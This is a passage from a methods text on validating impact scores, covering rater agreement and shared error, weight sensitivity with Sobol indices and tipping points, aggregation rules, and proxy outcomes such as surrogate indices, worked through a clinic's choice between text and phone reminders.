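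A model may also rate severity consistently higher or lower than people do, and the direction varies with the task. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) asked 31 experts and four open-weight models from 2024 to rate the consequences of an AI failure in each of 100 work activities, from 1 (minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). They grouped the activities by how much the models disagreed with one another.

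| Activities | Number | Models' mean | Technology experts' mean | Risk and management experts' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models agreed | 49 | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Models differed slightly | 17 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Models differed widely | 34 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

Gao and Huang emphasise the last row, where the management experts rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did. They attribute the gap to the legal liability that managers bear and models do not. But both groups of experts gave lower ratings than the models where the models agreed, and over all 100 activities the management experts averaged 3.35 against the models' 3.28, so the ratings don't show that people generally see more risk. In both the first and the last row, the experts' means are closer to the middle of the scale than the models' are, which could simply be because the experts' ratings are noisier.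 The management experts did rate the risk higher than the technology experts in the last row, which gives the liability explanation some support.

The gap is reversed for hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (2026) places nine language models on a scale calibrated with human ratings, and all nine labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person. Models from the same provider sometimes differed widely. The clinic therefore can't use a correction from another study and has to compare its own system with people on its own cases.

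### Agreement on a shared error

Models may agree closely and still make the same mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three frontier models rated the severity of actions by AI agents and reached an alpha of 0.91. Yet all three rated every level 6 attack as level 4, because their ratings reflected the worst single action and not the later step that made it more serious. The error was found only because the study had reference ratings for comparison.

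An agreement coefficient cannot reveal errors that all the raters share. Each rating can be thought of as the correct rating for the case, plus the shared error, plus the rater's own error, and only the last makes raters differ. If the shared error varies from case to case, the ICC counts that variation as real differences between cases, which raises the coefficient.

Adding similar raters does little to help. If the errors of n raters each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of r, the error of their mean has variance

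σ² × (r + (1 − r) / n).

With r = 0.5, the average of ten raters has a variance of 0.55σ², close to the 0.5σ² for two independent raters. Running one model repeatedly is even less informative. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) reports that a model reproduced its scores for AI advice across two runs, but acknowledges that using one opaque model to judge another is circular.

Experts with similar training can share a perspective in the same way. *Disability Weights*, a forum post on the history of the GBD weights, reports that the original panel's results correlated well with the average of nine other expert panels. But when Salomon and colleagues surveyed the public instead, the weight for blindness fell by two thirds, so the experts' agreement had not shown that other people would share their judgement. Similarly, *Disability Weights Estimates From India in 2018* reports a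 rank correlation of 0.82 between the weights from two Indian states, but only 0.10 between the Indian weights and those of the 2015 GBD study.

The clinic should therefore choose raters who are likely to make different mistakes, such as patients, nurses and receptionists, and compare the groups as well as the individuals. It can also include a few cases whose level is fixed by definition. A death, for example, has to go at the top of the scale, so a rater or model that puts it lower is wrong, however many others agree.

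### How far the ratings spread

Because the clinic's choice reverses at 0.22, the validator needs to know how many ratings fall on each side of that figure. The coefficient is a poor guide to this. For example, suppose that two panels of five raters each rate many effects whose severities have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that raters within each panel differ on every effect about as much as they do on worsened illness.

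| Panel | Ratings of worsened illness | ICC | Choices implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.99 | Three for A, two for B |
| Second | 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.81 | Five for B |

The first panel agrees almost perfectly but splits on the policy. The second is much less precise, and yet every member's rating supports B.

Correlations between surveys can mislead in a similar way, because they ignore differences in level. If one group rates every illness half as severe as another does, the correlation between their ratings is still 1. Salomon and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.9 between the individual surveys and the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. They present this as strong evidence of common values. But the household surveys included only questions about which of two people was healthier, not the questions that compare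 illness with death. Their results therefore can't show whether the countries agree on absolute levels, which an impact score depends on.

In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 37,318 people in Japan. The rank correlation with the 2013 GBD weights was 0.88, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. The Japanese weight for losing a toe was 13 times the GBD weight. Part of the variation is noise, since respondents who saw the same pair of conditions twice changed their answer in 21.6% of cases. Translation may also explain some of it, as moderate infection received a higher weight than severe infection.

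Suppose the illness in the clinic's score is a severe acute infection, and the clinic takes the infection's severity from one of these studies.

| Source | Weight for a severe acute infection | 95% uncertainty interval | Better policy at this weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBD 2010 | 0.210 | 0.139 to 0.298 | A, by 0.04 points |
| GBD 2013 | 0.133 | 0.088 to 0.190 | A, by 0.32 points |
| Japan | 0.242 | 0.163 to 0.340 | B, by 0.07 points |

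All three are below the system's 0.3, and two of them reverse the choice. The GBD 2010 and Japanese intervals include 0.22, so neither study determines the choice even for its own respondents. The clinic would also need to adjust for duration, because a disability weight applies to the time a person spends in a state, and an infection that lasts two weeks causes far less health loss than one that lasts a year. Disability weights also don't cover lost time, which is not a loss of health.

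The severity of lost time matters just as much. The system sets it at 0.0005, but if it is above 0.000675, A becomes the better policy. Few raters could distinguish these two numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, so the clinic should ask them how many people would have to lose a few minutes for the total to be as bad as one worsened illness. The system's severities imply 600 people, and A becomes the better policy if the raters' answer is below about 440.

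Such questions are hard to answer, however. Nomura and colleagues asked people to choose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing a larger number of long-term illnesses. About half chose each programme regardless of how severe the illness was, so the researchers had to use answers from the 2010 study to set the scale. The clinic can check for this problem by giving different raters different numbers of people. If the share of raters who consider the illness worse is the same whether the alternative is 100 or 5,000 people losing a few minutes, their answers don't show whether they consider the illness equivalent to more or fewer than 440 people losing that time.

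## Testing how far the result depends on the weights

People who agree on how severe a worsened illness is can still disagree about how much weight to give health relative to patients' time. A validator can't confirm from any record that the clinic's weights, 0.6 for health and 0.4 for time, are right, but can test how much the choice between text messages (Option A) and phone calls (Option B) depends on them.

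### What a weight means

In a sum, weights set an exchange rate between effects. At the clinic, the severities alone imply that one worsened illness counts as much as the lost time of 600 people, and the weights raise that number to 900. Only the final figure affects the choice. A rater who thinks health should come first may therefore raise both the severity of illness and its weight for that reason, counting the same judgement twice. To avoid this, the clinic can ask people whether they accept the figure of 900.

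Users often read weights as measures of importance. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) illustrates the mistake with a dean who averages each lecturer's marks for publications, teaching and administration. If the marks are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average and the other two for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6%, but its own formula gives 11%.) Equal variances don't solve the problem if the marks are correlated. If only teaching and administration are correlated, at 0.7, the squared correlation with the average is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications.

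To measure the real influence of an input x on a total y, Paruolo and colleagues use

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

which is the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if x were fixed. For unrelated inputs in a weighted sum, it is proportional to the squared weight times the input's variance. Suppose the clinic's system scores many decisions, and the subtotals for illness have a standard deviation of 0.2 while those for lost time have one of 1.0. Illness then contributes 0.6² × 0.2² = 0.014 to the variance and lost time contributes 0.4² × 1.0² = 0.16. Illness has the larger weight but accounts for only 8% of the differences between scores.

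Published indices have the same problem. In the 2009 Human Development Index, a UN measure that ranks countries, income had three times the weight of school enrolment. But fixing income would have cut the index's variance by 84%, and fixing enrolment would have cut it by 81%, because all the indicators rise and fall together. Paruolo and colleagues call weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators had equal weights, but fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth. They also looked for positive weights that would give each indicator its stated importance, and found that none existed for four of the five indices they tried.

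Paruolo and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, choosing the weights that bring each component's actual influence closest to its stated importance. This may suit a league table, but it would be wrong for an impact score. If every reminder policy led to the same number of illnesses, illness should have no influence on the choice between them, however much it matters.

### Ranges, tipping points and random draws

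The validator first writes down a defensible range for each weight and where that range comes from. Suppose members of the patients' council put the health weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the clinic's doctors put it between 0.6 and 0.8. The full range is then 0.4 to 0.8.

The next step is to find the tipping point, the weight at which the choice changes. If w is the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on time, the scores are

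A: 3.0w + 2.0(1 − w) = 2 + w

B: 1.2w + 4.0(1 − w) = 4 − 2.8w.

The two are equal when w = 2 / 3.8 = 0.526, and B does less harm when w is higher. In other words, B is better if one worsened illness is worse than 667 people losing a few minutes, because B avoids six worsened illnesses but makes 4,000 more people lose time (4,000 / 6 ≈ 667).

The validator then draws weights at random from the range, recalculates both scores for each draw and reports how often each option ranks first. With a uniform distribution from 0.4 to 0.8, B wins in (0.8 − 0.526) / 0.4 = 68% of draws. A simulation is hardly necessary for two options and one free weight, but a score with a dozen effects needs one because it has no single tipping point. The weights must add up to 1, so the validator rescales each draw and discards it if any rescaled weight falls outside its range.

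The 68% depends on which quantity the validator draws at random, so it is not the probability that B is the better policy. A health weight between 0.4 and 0.8 corresponds to an exchange rate between 400 and 2,400 people per illness. If the validator draws the exchange rate uniformly from that range instead, B wins in 87% of draws. Neither distribution is more correct, so the tipping point is safer to report first.

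### Changing several inputs at once

A common shortcut is to change one input and leave the others at their central values, which can make a choice look much safer than it is. With all inputs at their central values, B leads by 0.28 points. B still leads by 0.05 if the health weight falls to 0.54, and by 0.10 if either the severity of illness falls to 0.25 or phone calls prevent five illnesses instead of six. If all three changes happen together, A leads by 0.25 points.

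Changing one input at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Raising the severity of illness from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.48 points to B's lead when the health weight is 0.4, but 0.96 points when the weight is 0.8.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, separate the two kinds of influence. For a result Y and an input X,

first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

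total index = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the S that Paruolo and colleagues use. It measures the share of variance that X explains by itself, averaged over the other inputs. The total index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if everything except X were fixed, so it includes every interaction involving X. If the inputs are independent and there are no interactions, the two indices are equal and the first-order indices add up to 1. If the inputs are correlated, the first-order indices can add up to more than 1, as they do in the Human Development Index.

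At the clinic, let w be the health weight, s the severity of worsened illness and d the probability that a missed appointment delays treatment. Phone calls prevent 10,000 × 0.06 × 0.20 × d = 120d illnesses, so B's lead is

Y = w × s × 120d − 2(1 − w).

Suppose the three inputs vary independently and uniformly, w from 0.4 to 0.8, s from 0.15 to 0.45 and d from 0.025 to 0.075. Averaging Y over s and d gives 3.8w − 2, whose variance is 3.8² × 0.4² / 12 = 0.193. The total variance of Y is 0.403, so the first-order index of the weight w is 0.193 / 0.403 = 0.48. The table also gives the indices for the choice, which is 1 when B wins and 0 when A wins.

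| Input | B's lead: first-order | B's lead: total | Choice: first-order | Choice: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health weight | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Severity of worsened illness | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Probability of delay | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Left over for interactions | 0.04 | | 0.35 | |

B wins in 63% of these draws, slightly fewer than when only the weight varied. Interactions account for only 4% of the variance in B's lead but about 35% of the variance in the choice, because a small change in one input reverses the choice only when the other inputs have already made the two options' scores nearly equal. A validator who cares about the ranking should therefore calculate the indices for the ranking and use the total indices, which include interactions. Judging by these indices, the clinic would gain most from narrowing the disagreement about the weight.

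### The rule for adding up

Adding the effects together is also a choice, and the validator can vary it like any other input. One alternative is a weighted product, which raises each subtotal to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Another is a worst-case rule, which compares only the largest weighted contribution under each option. Many indices also normalise their inputs before adding them, for instance by dividing each by its largest value, or by min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1.

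| Rule | A | B | B wins if the health weight is above | Share of draws from 0.4 to 0.8 that favour B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 2.32 | 0.526 | 68% |
| Weighted product | 2.55 | 1.94 | 0.431 | 92% |
| Largest contribution | 1.80 | 1.60 | 0.571 | 57% |
| Sum, each effect divided by its largest value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.455 | 86% |
| Sum after min-max scaling | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 75% |

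B wins under all five rules at the clinic's weight of 0.6. But at 0.5, A wins under the sum and the worst-case rule, B wins under the product and the first kind of scaling, and the two tie under min-max scaling.

Some of these rules deserve more trust than others. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that min-max scaling can increase the effect of an indicator that varies little. With only two options, the scaling removes the size of every difference, so B would get the same 0.40 if it prevented one illness instead of six. Adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose the clinic also considers sending no reminders, with 25 illnesses and no lost time. Under min-max scaling, A now scores 0.37, B still scores 0.40 and no reminders scores 0.60, so adding an option that nobody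 wants moves A ahead of B. The weighted product is worse, because an option with no lost time scores zero and wins however many people fall ill. An impact score already puts its effects on a common scale of severity, so it should not need normalising, and a plain sum is usually the easiest rule to defend.

The discount rate and the cut-off for small effects also need testing. If the illnesses occur a year after the lost time, A becomes the better option only at a discount rate above 35% a year. If they occur ten years later, about 3% is enough. At the original weights, a clinic that ignores effects with a severity below 0.001 drops lost time, and B wins by 1.08 points. A clinic that ignores effects with a probability below 0.01 drops illness instead, and A wins by 0.80.

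### Published rankings under other assumptions

University rankings show how much these choices can matter. Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, tested two rankings, from Shanghai's Jiao Tong University and the Times Higher Education Supplement, on 88 universities that appeared in both. They calculated 70 versions of each ranking. They kept all six indicators or dropped one at a time, tried four ways of setting the weights, and combined the indicators by adding, by multiplying or by a voting rule based on ranks.

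Harvard stayed in the top five of the Times ranking in every version. Kyoto, ranked 24th among the 88 universities, could come anywhere from about 21st to 65th, and Basel, ranked 68th, anywhere from 21st to 88th. When Saisana and D'Hombres combined the indicators of both rankings, the ranges were still too wide to give about 50 of the 88 a meaningful rank.

These ranges combine the effects of all the choices, so they don't show how far Kyoto would have moved if only the weights had changed. One of the four weighting methods gives each university the weights that suit it best. This is useful for testing whether a low rank is deserved, but it is hardly a neutral alternative. The percentages in such a study are shares of the versions tested, so adding more versions of one kind would change them.

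Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011) found in *Rickety numbers* that the two university rankings could not support conclusions about individual universities or countries, but that comparisons between large regions, such as Europe and the United States, were more robust. An impact score might similarly separate a harmful group of policies from a fairly harmless one but be unable to rank the policies within either group.

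A recent AI risk score has had much less testing of this kind. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, rate 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as leaks of personal data, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a weighted sum of six parts:

The aggregate score is a weighted sum that gives likelihood and impact a weight of 0.35, context, governance and residual risk 0.15 each, and technical exposure and deployment environment 0.10 each.

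The first part is a curve that rises with the product of likelihood and impact. Muhammad and colleagues describe the weights as a balanced profile for general-purpose systems, and say that organisations can set their own by expert judgement or statistical methods. They don't derive the default values from a survey or from data on harm. They run simulations with random inputs but fixed weights, and leave other sets of weights to future work. The narrow spread of the simulated scores, with standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015, is therefore not evidence of how much the weights matter.

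In the paper's main table, all 29 groups have the same values for the last five parts. Those parts carry 65% of the weight but add the same 0.4375 to every score, so they don't affect the ranking, which would stay the same under any positive weights. The weights can still change the risk tiers. Six groups, including false outputs and cultural bias in training, score 0.705, just above the 0.70 cut-off for "high" risk. If the weight on likelihood and impact fell from 0.35 to below 0.30 and the others rose in proportion, all six would drop to "moderate".

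Some of the simulation results also conflict with the formula. For missing audit trails, Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised the score by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula it falls by 0.0075. They also name different parts as the most influential for different groups, but the five shared parts have the same weights and random distributions in every group, so each part has the same effect on every group's score. A validator can find errors like these by recalculating a few scores by hand before running any simulation.

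### The range, and disagreement within it

A result can hold over one range of weights and fail over another. If the clinic had asked only people who put the health weight between 0.55 and 0.8, B would have won every draw. With a range of 0.3 to 0.6, B would have won 25% of them. The validator should therefore record the source of each range before calculating any results, because anyone who knows the tipping point can choose a range that avoids it.

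Random draws also can't reveal an effect that the score omits, because that effect has a weight of zero in every draw. Suppose relatives sometimes answer the clinic's calls and learn about a condition the patient wanted to keep private. If this happens to ten patients, with a severity of 0.1 and a weight of 0.3, it adds 0.30 points to B's score and A becomes the better option. If the score omitted this effect, B's share of the draws would still be 68%.

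Averaging the weights of the patients' council and the doctors would hide their disagreement, just as averaging conflicting severity ratings does. At 0.5, the midpoint of the council's range, A wins by 0.10 points, and at 0.7, the midpoint of the doctors' range, B wins by 0.66. Paruolo and colleagues cite an expert commission on measuring economic and social progress, which complained that the "normative implications" of the weights in composite indices "are seldom made explicit or justified".

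The 68% also hides the disagreement because it is an average of two results: B wins over the doctors' whole range but over only 37% of the patients' range. The clinic should report these figures separately, along with the exchange rate at which the choice changes, 667 people per illness. It would still have to pick one policy, but the managers would then have to say openly that they are following the doctors over most of the range that the patients gave, and the patients could object.

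## Using proxy outcomes in place of the missing ones

Whichever weights the managers choose, they will apply them to predicted illnesses and lost time that the clinic mostly can't observe. The clinic may still be able to observe a proxy outcome, and the kind of proxy it needs depends on why the real outcome is missing.

| Why the outcome is missing | Proxy | At the clinic | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
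| Delayed | A surrogate, an early outcome through which the decision acts on the later one | Missed appointments by June, in place of illness next year | The policy affects illness only through missed appointments |
| Diffuse | A related measurement, in which the outcome leaves a trace | Repeat calls in the phone log, in place of lost time | Patients who lose time leave the same trace wherever the clinic looks |
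| Counterfactual | An expert's judgement of what would have happened | A nurse's estimate of whether a patient who fell ill would have stayed well with prompt treatment | The nurse's probabilities are right for cases that nobody can check |

A proxy can mislead even when it is closely related to the outcome it replaces. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which predicted health-care costs were used in place of health needs to choose patients for a care programme. In the US, Black patients often cost considerably less than white patients with similar needs, so an algorithm trained on costs may favour healthier white patients over sicker Black ones.

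### Prentice's criterion

*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) quotes the statistician Ross Prentice on why medical researchers wanted surrogates: measuring the main outcome of a trial can be "unduly invasive, uncomfortable or expensive". In 1989 Prentice proposed the condition that a surrogate should meet. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome, then

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

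In words, once we know S, knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict Y. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, give the example of surgery on a tumour. Tumour size is a valid surrogate for life expectancy if patients with tumours of the same size can expect to live equally long, whether or not they had the operation. This requires that the surgery affects survival only through tumour size, and that no unmeasured factor influences both tumour size and survival.

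The clinic's score already uses missed appointments as a surrogate. Under text messages (Option A), patients miss 1,000 appointments, and 1% of these (0.05 × 0.20) lead to worsened illness, for a total of 10 cases. But if the patients who miss appointments under text messages are mostly high-risk, the rate may be 3%, for a total of 30 cases. A's true score would then be 6.20 instead of 2.60, although the clinic would count the same 1,000 missed appointments. If the rate under phone calls (Option B) is still 1%, Prentice's criterion fails, because the policy helps predict who falls ill even among patients who missed an appointment.

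Recording each patient's risk can correct this. Suppose a missed appointment leads to worsened illness for 5.5% of high-risk patients and 0.5% of the others. In the clinic's old records, high-risk patients account for a tenth of missed appointments, so the average rate is 1%. If they account for half of the 1,000 appointments missed under text messages, the prediction becomes 500 × 0.055 + 500 × 0.005 = 30 cases, which is correct. This method works only for risks that the clinic has recorded.

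Sometimes the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients in whom such drugs had worked, then gave some of them a placebo instead. Patients who took encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo, because the drugs also harmed them in a way that the surrogate didn't measure.

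A change can improve a proxy that is positively correlated with the true outcome and still make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A hidden common cause of the proxy and the outcome can produce it, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). The paper's example is a change to an online service that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

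### The surrogate index

One early outcome will rarely capture everything a policy does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several, which together are more likely to cover every route from the treatment to the later outcome. Their method needs an experiment that records the treatment and the early outcomes, and a second dataset that records the early outcomes and the later one. It has three steps:

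1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply the model to each person in the experiment. The prediction is that person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's average. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

If the model is linear, the estimate is the sum of the effects on the early outcomes, each multiplied by its coefficient. In the clinic example, the only early outcome is missed appointments, which has a coefficient of 0.01. The effect of phone calls on missed appointments is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the estimated effect on illness is 0.01 × −0.06 = −0.0006, or six fewer illnesses among 10,000 patients. A trial would need only about 280 patients in each arm to detect the effect on missed appointments, compared with 30,000 to detect the effect on illness. But the smaller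 trial would not test whether the coefficient is right.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing that affects the outcomes also determines who gets the treatment, once we account for recorded characteristics. Randomisation ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early outcomes together satisfy Prentice's criterion, given the characteristics recorded before treatment.
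- **Comparability:** the early outcomes predict the later one in the same way in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues point out that these assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications, so a validator who has only the two datasets can't find evidence against them.

The paper shows that when surrogacy fails, a linear index misses β × (1 − R²), where β is the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogates and R² is the share of the variance in treatment assignment that the surrogates explain. Suppose staff who phone patients also notice symptoms, and so prevent two more illnesses. Missed appointments explain only about 1% of the variance in who got which policy, so the index would miss nearly all of this benefit.

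Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, a trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.37 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. An index based on the first six quarters of employment gave an estimate of 6.73 points for the same effect, with a standard error of 0.7. By contrast, the average effect observed to date took more than six years to come within the 95% confidence interval of the nine-year result.

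The Riverside test was easier than a real forecast would be. Athey and colleagues fitted the model to nine years of data from the trial's own treatment group, so comparability held by design. They also checked how well each period reproduced the known answer before choosing six quarters, although longer periods gave similar estimates of around 6 points.

A harder test was to apply the Riverside model to Los Angeles, San Diego and Alameda, which ran different versions of the programme. Its predictions closely matched the nine-year effects there. This is good evidence that employment can be predicted from earlier employment, but the clinic wants to predict one kind of outcome, illness, from another, missed appointments.

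### Later tests

Bernard, Lee and Wang tested the index on nine randomised trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. They estimated the long-term effects from earlier surveys alone, then compared these estimates with the effects the trials measured. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever prediction method they used. Its standard errors were about half as large as those of the trials' estimates, so a biased index can look precise.

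Bernard and colleagues attribute the bias to missing surrogates and to errors in the predictive model. They did not find that the bias depended on how accurately the model predicted the long-term outcome, so high predictive accuracy is weak evidence that a surrogate will give the right estimate of the effect.

They suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This would be risky in an impact score, because a method that underestimates on average can still overestimate in a particular case. A cautious estimate of harm also needs an upper bound rather than a lower one.

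The estimates depend heavily on which surrogates are used. In an earlier talk, Bernard described a test on two trials in Colombia that paid students to stay in education. With all the early outcomes, the index gave estimates within the trials' 95% confidence intervals for effects measured 12 years after the start. With only school enrolment in 2006 to 2008, the estimates were near zero, far from the trial's result. Enrolment in higher education by 2012 gave much better estimates, but left only four years to forecast. A discussant added that two of the three programmes had long-term effects close to zero, which are easy to reproduce.

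*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months.

In one exception, Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, and users at first spent less time on the site but after a year spent more than the control group. The clinic's patients might similarly respond well to phone calls in the first months and then stop answering, which a review in June would miss.

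The participants also found that it is often hard to find a better surrogate than the early value of the outcome itself. When that value is unavailable, *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) advises against simply picking the proxies most correlated with the later outcome. In its simulations, regularised regressions, which limit the influence of noise, consistently did better.

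### Traces of a diffuse outcome

Some proxies are caused by the outcome. For example, economists use satellite images to measure effects spread over large areas, such as poverty or crop burning, and a fire changes the image of a field. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) shows that treating such an image as a surrogate can bias the estimated effect by any amount and even reverse its sign. Yet about half of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024 predict the outcome from the image and then use the prediction as if it were the outcome.

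The clinic could make the same mistake with its phone log. Suppose 30% of patients who lose time phone the clinic again within a day, and 5% of the others do. The clinic surveys a sample in which half the patients lost time. In that sample, 86% of the patients who phoned again had lost time, compared with 42% of those who did not phone again. The table shows the results if the clinic applies these percentages to the log under each policy.

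| | Text messages | Phone calls | More people losing time under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually lose time | 40% | 80% | 4,000 |
| Patients who phone again | 15% | 25% | |
| Lost time predicted from the log | 49% | 53% | 430 |
| Lost time with the correction below | 40% | 80% | 4,000 |

The predictions make B's additional lost time look like 0.09 points instead of 0.80. A repeat call is only weak evidence about any one patient, so the predictions are pulled towards the survey's average of 50%.

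Rambachan and colleagues instead assume that the outcome affects the proxy in the same way in both samples. At the clinic, losing time raises the probability of a repeat call from 0.05 to 0.30, an increase of 0.25. Repeat calls are 10 percentage points more common under B, so lost time must be 10 / 0.25 = 40 percentage points more common.

If the survey covers only one policy, the correction also assumes that the policy affects repeat calls only through lost time. Phone reminders could violate this assumption, since patients who see a missed call from the clinic may quickly phone back without losing enough time to count. If these callbacks raised repeat calls under B from 25% to 30%, the clinic would conclude that every patient lost time.

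The correction also better reflects uncertainty when the trace is weak. If patients who lose time are hardly more likely to phone again, the clinic divides by a number close to zero, and its estimate becomes very uncertain. Rambachan and colleagues note that the common practice would instead give a precise estimate of zero. For a diffuse effect, that could easily be mistaken for evidence of no harm.

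They tested their method in a partly simulated exercise based on a trial of biometric payment cards in India, with satellite images as the proxy for village poverty. The method used poverty data for only half of the villages but recovered the effect as precisely as an unbiased regression with data for all of them. The common practice gave estimates that could be too high or too low.

### Experts' judgement of what would have happened

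Experts can estimate counterfactual outcomes that no later measurement can reveal. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they expect not to recover. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at one medical centre. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, because life support was withdrawn or another fatal complication occurred.

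Three to five experts independently reviewed each of these 1,429 cases. They estimated the probability that the patient would have woken and survived to leave hospital if treatment had continued, choosing from seven ranges between zero and "more likely than not". The experts all put the probability at 1% or less for 518 patients and above 1% for 225. They disagreed about whether it was above 1% for the other 686 (48%), and differences near such a low threshold can affect whether treatment continues.

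Shen and colleagues then trained models to predict recovery, varying how strongly the training pushed them to match the experts' average estimates. The table shows three of these models. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a patient who recovered above one who did not.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
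| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate pressure to match experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong pressure to match experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

All three models rank patients about equally well, but their probabilities are very different. The model closest to the experts gives far too low a probability of recovery to patients whose outcomes are known. Of those patients, 68% recovered, so assigning each of them a probability of 0.68 would give a Brier score of 0.22, much better than this model's 0.407.

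The experts may still have been right about the hidden cases, which were generally more severe. The published figures imply that, among patients with known outcomes, about a fifth of those in the deepest category of coma recovered. Two thirds of the hidden cases were in that category, yet most of the experts' ratings for hidden cases were 1% or less. Doctors may have continued treatment for the patients with the best chances, using signs that the category leaves out, or the experts may have been too pessimistic. These data are consistent with either explanation.

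Shen and colleagues therefore treat the labels as evidence of what experts believe, not as true outcomes. The labels can show that a model's probabilities differ from the experts' and where the experts disagree with each other, but not who is right, because experts who agree may share an error, just as severity raters may. Shared error is a particular danger here because a doctor who wrongly gives up on a patient never sees the recovery that would have revealed the mistake.

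The clinic could ask nurses to review patients who fell ill after a missed appointment and estimate the probability that prompt treatment would have kept them well. It should mix in patients who did get prompt treatment, with their outcomes removed from the files, and check whether the nurses' probabilities for those patients are calibrated. If they are not, the clinic has little reason to trust the estimates for patients who missed appointments. Even good calibration supports those estimates only on the assumption that the nurses judge both groups equally well.

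### Choosing a proxy and carrying its error into the score

A clinic that wants to use a proxy could proceed as follows:

1. Write down how the policy leads to the harm, and whether the proxy comes before the harm or after it. A surrogate index suits a proxy that comes before, and the correction for traces suits one that comes after.
2. List the ways in which the policy could change the proxy without changing the harm, or the harm without changing the proxy. For example, patients might cancel appointments instead of missing them, which would reduce missed appointments but not delays.
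3. Look for an early measure of the harm itself. Emergency admissions by June are closer to next year's illnesses than missed appointments are, though there will be fewer to count.
4. Fix the proxy and the formula, then test them on past policy changes for which both the early and the later outcomes are known.
5. Include the errors found in these tests in the uncertainty of the score.

The test on past changes should check whether policies that reduced missed appointments also reduced illness by the predicted amount. It isn't enough that patients who miss appointments fall ill more often. Sigerson and colleagues report that experts prefer surrogates learned from past experiments for this reason, but that few platforms have enough long experiments to learn from. A single clinic would have far too few illnesses for this test, so it would need to pool its records with other clinics.

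While the clinic waits for the later outcomes, it can treat an intermediate outcome as the target, a check that Athey and colleagues propose. For example, it could use the first month's data to predict the effect on treatment delays at six months, then compare the prediction with the effect it observes.

Passing such a test means little if the sample is small. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) deliberately used an invalid surrogate in data on 445 people from a job-training experiment. The surrogate was their earnings before the programme began, which the programme couldn't have affected. With later earnings available for a fifth of the participants, the surrogate index missed 92% of the target effect of $1,794, but a diagnostic test detected the problem in only 15% of random splits of the data. Even with later earnings for half of the participants, the test detected it in only 37%.

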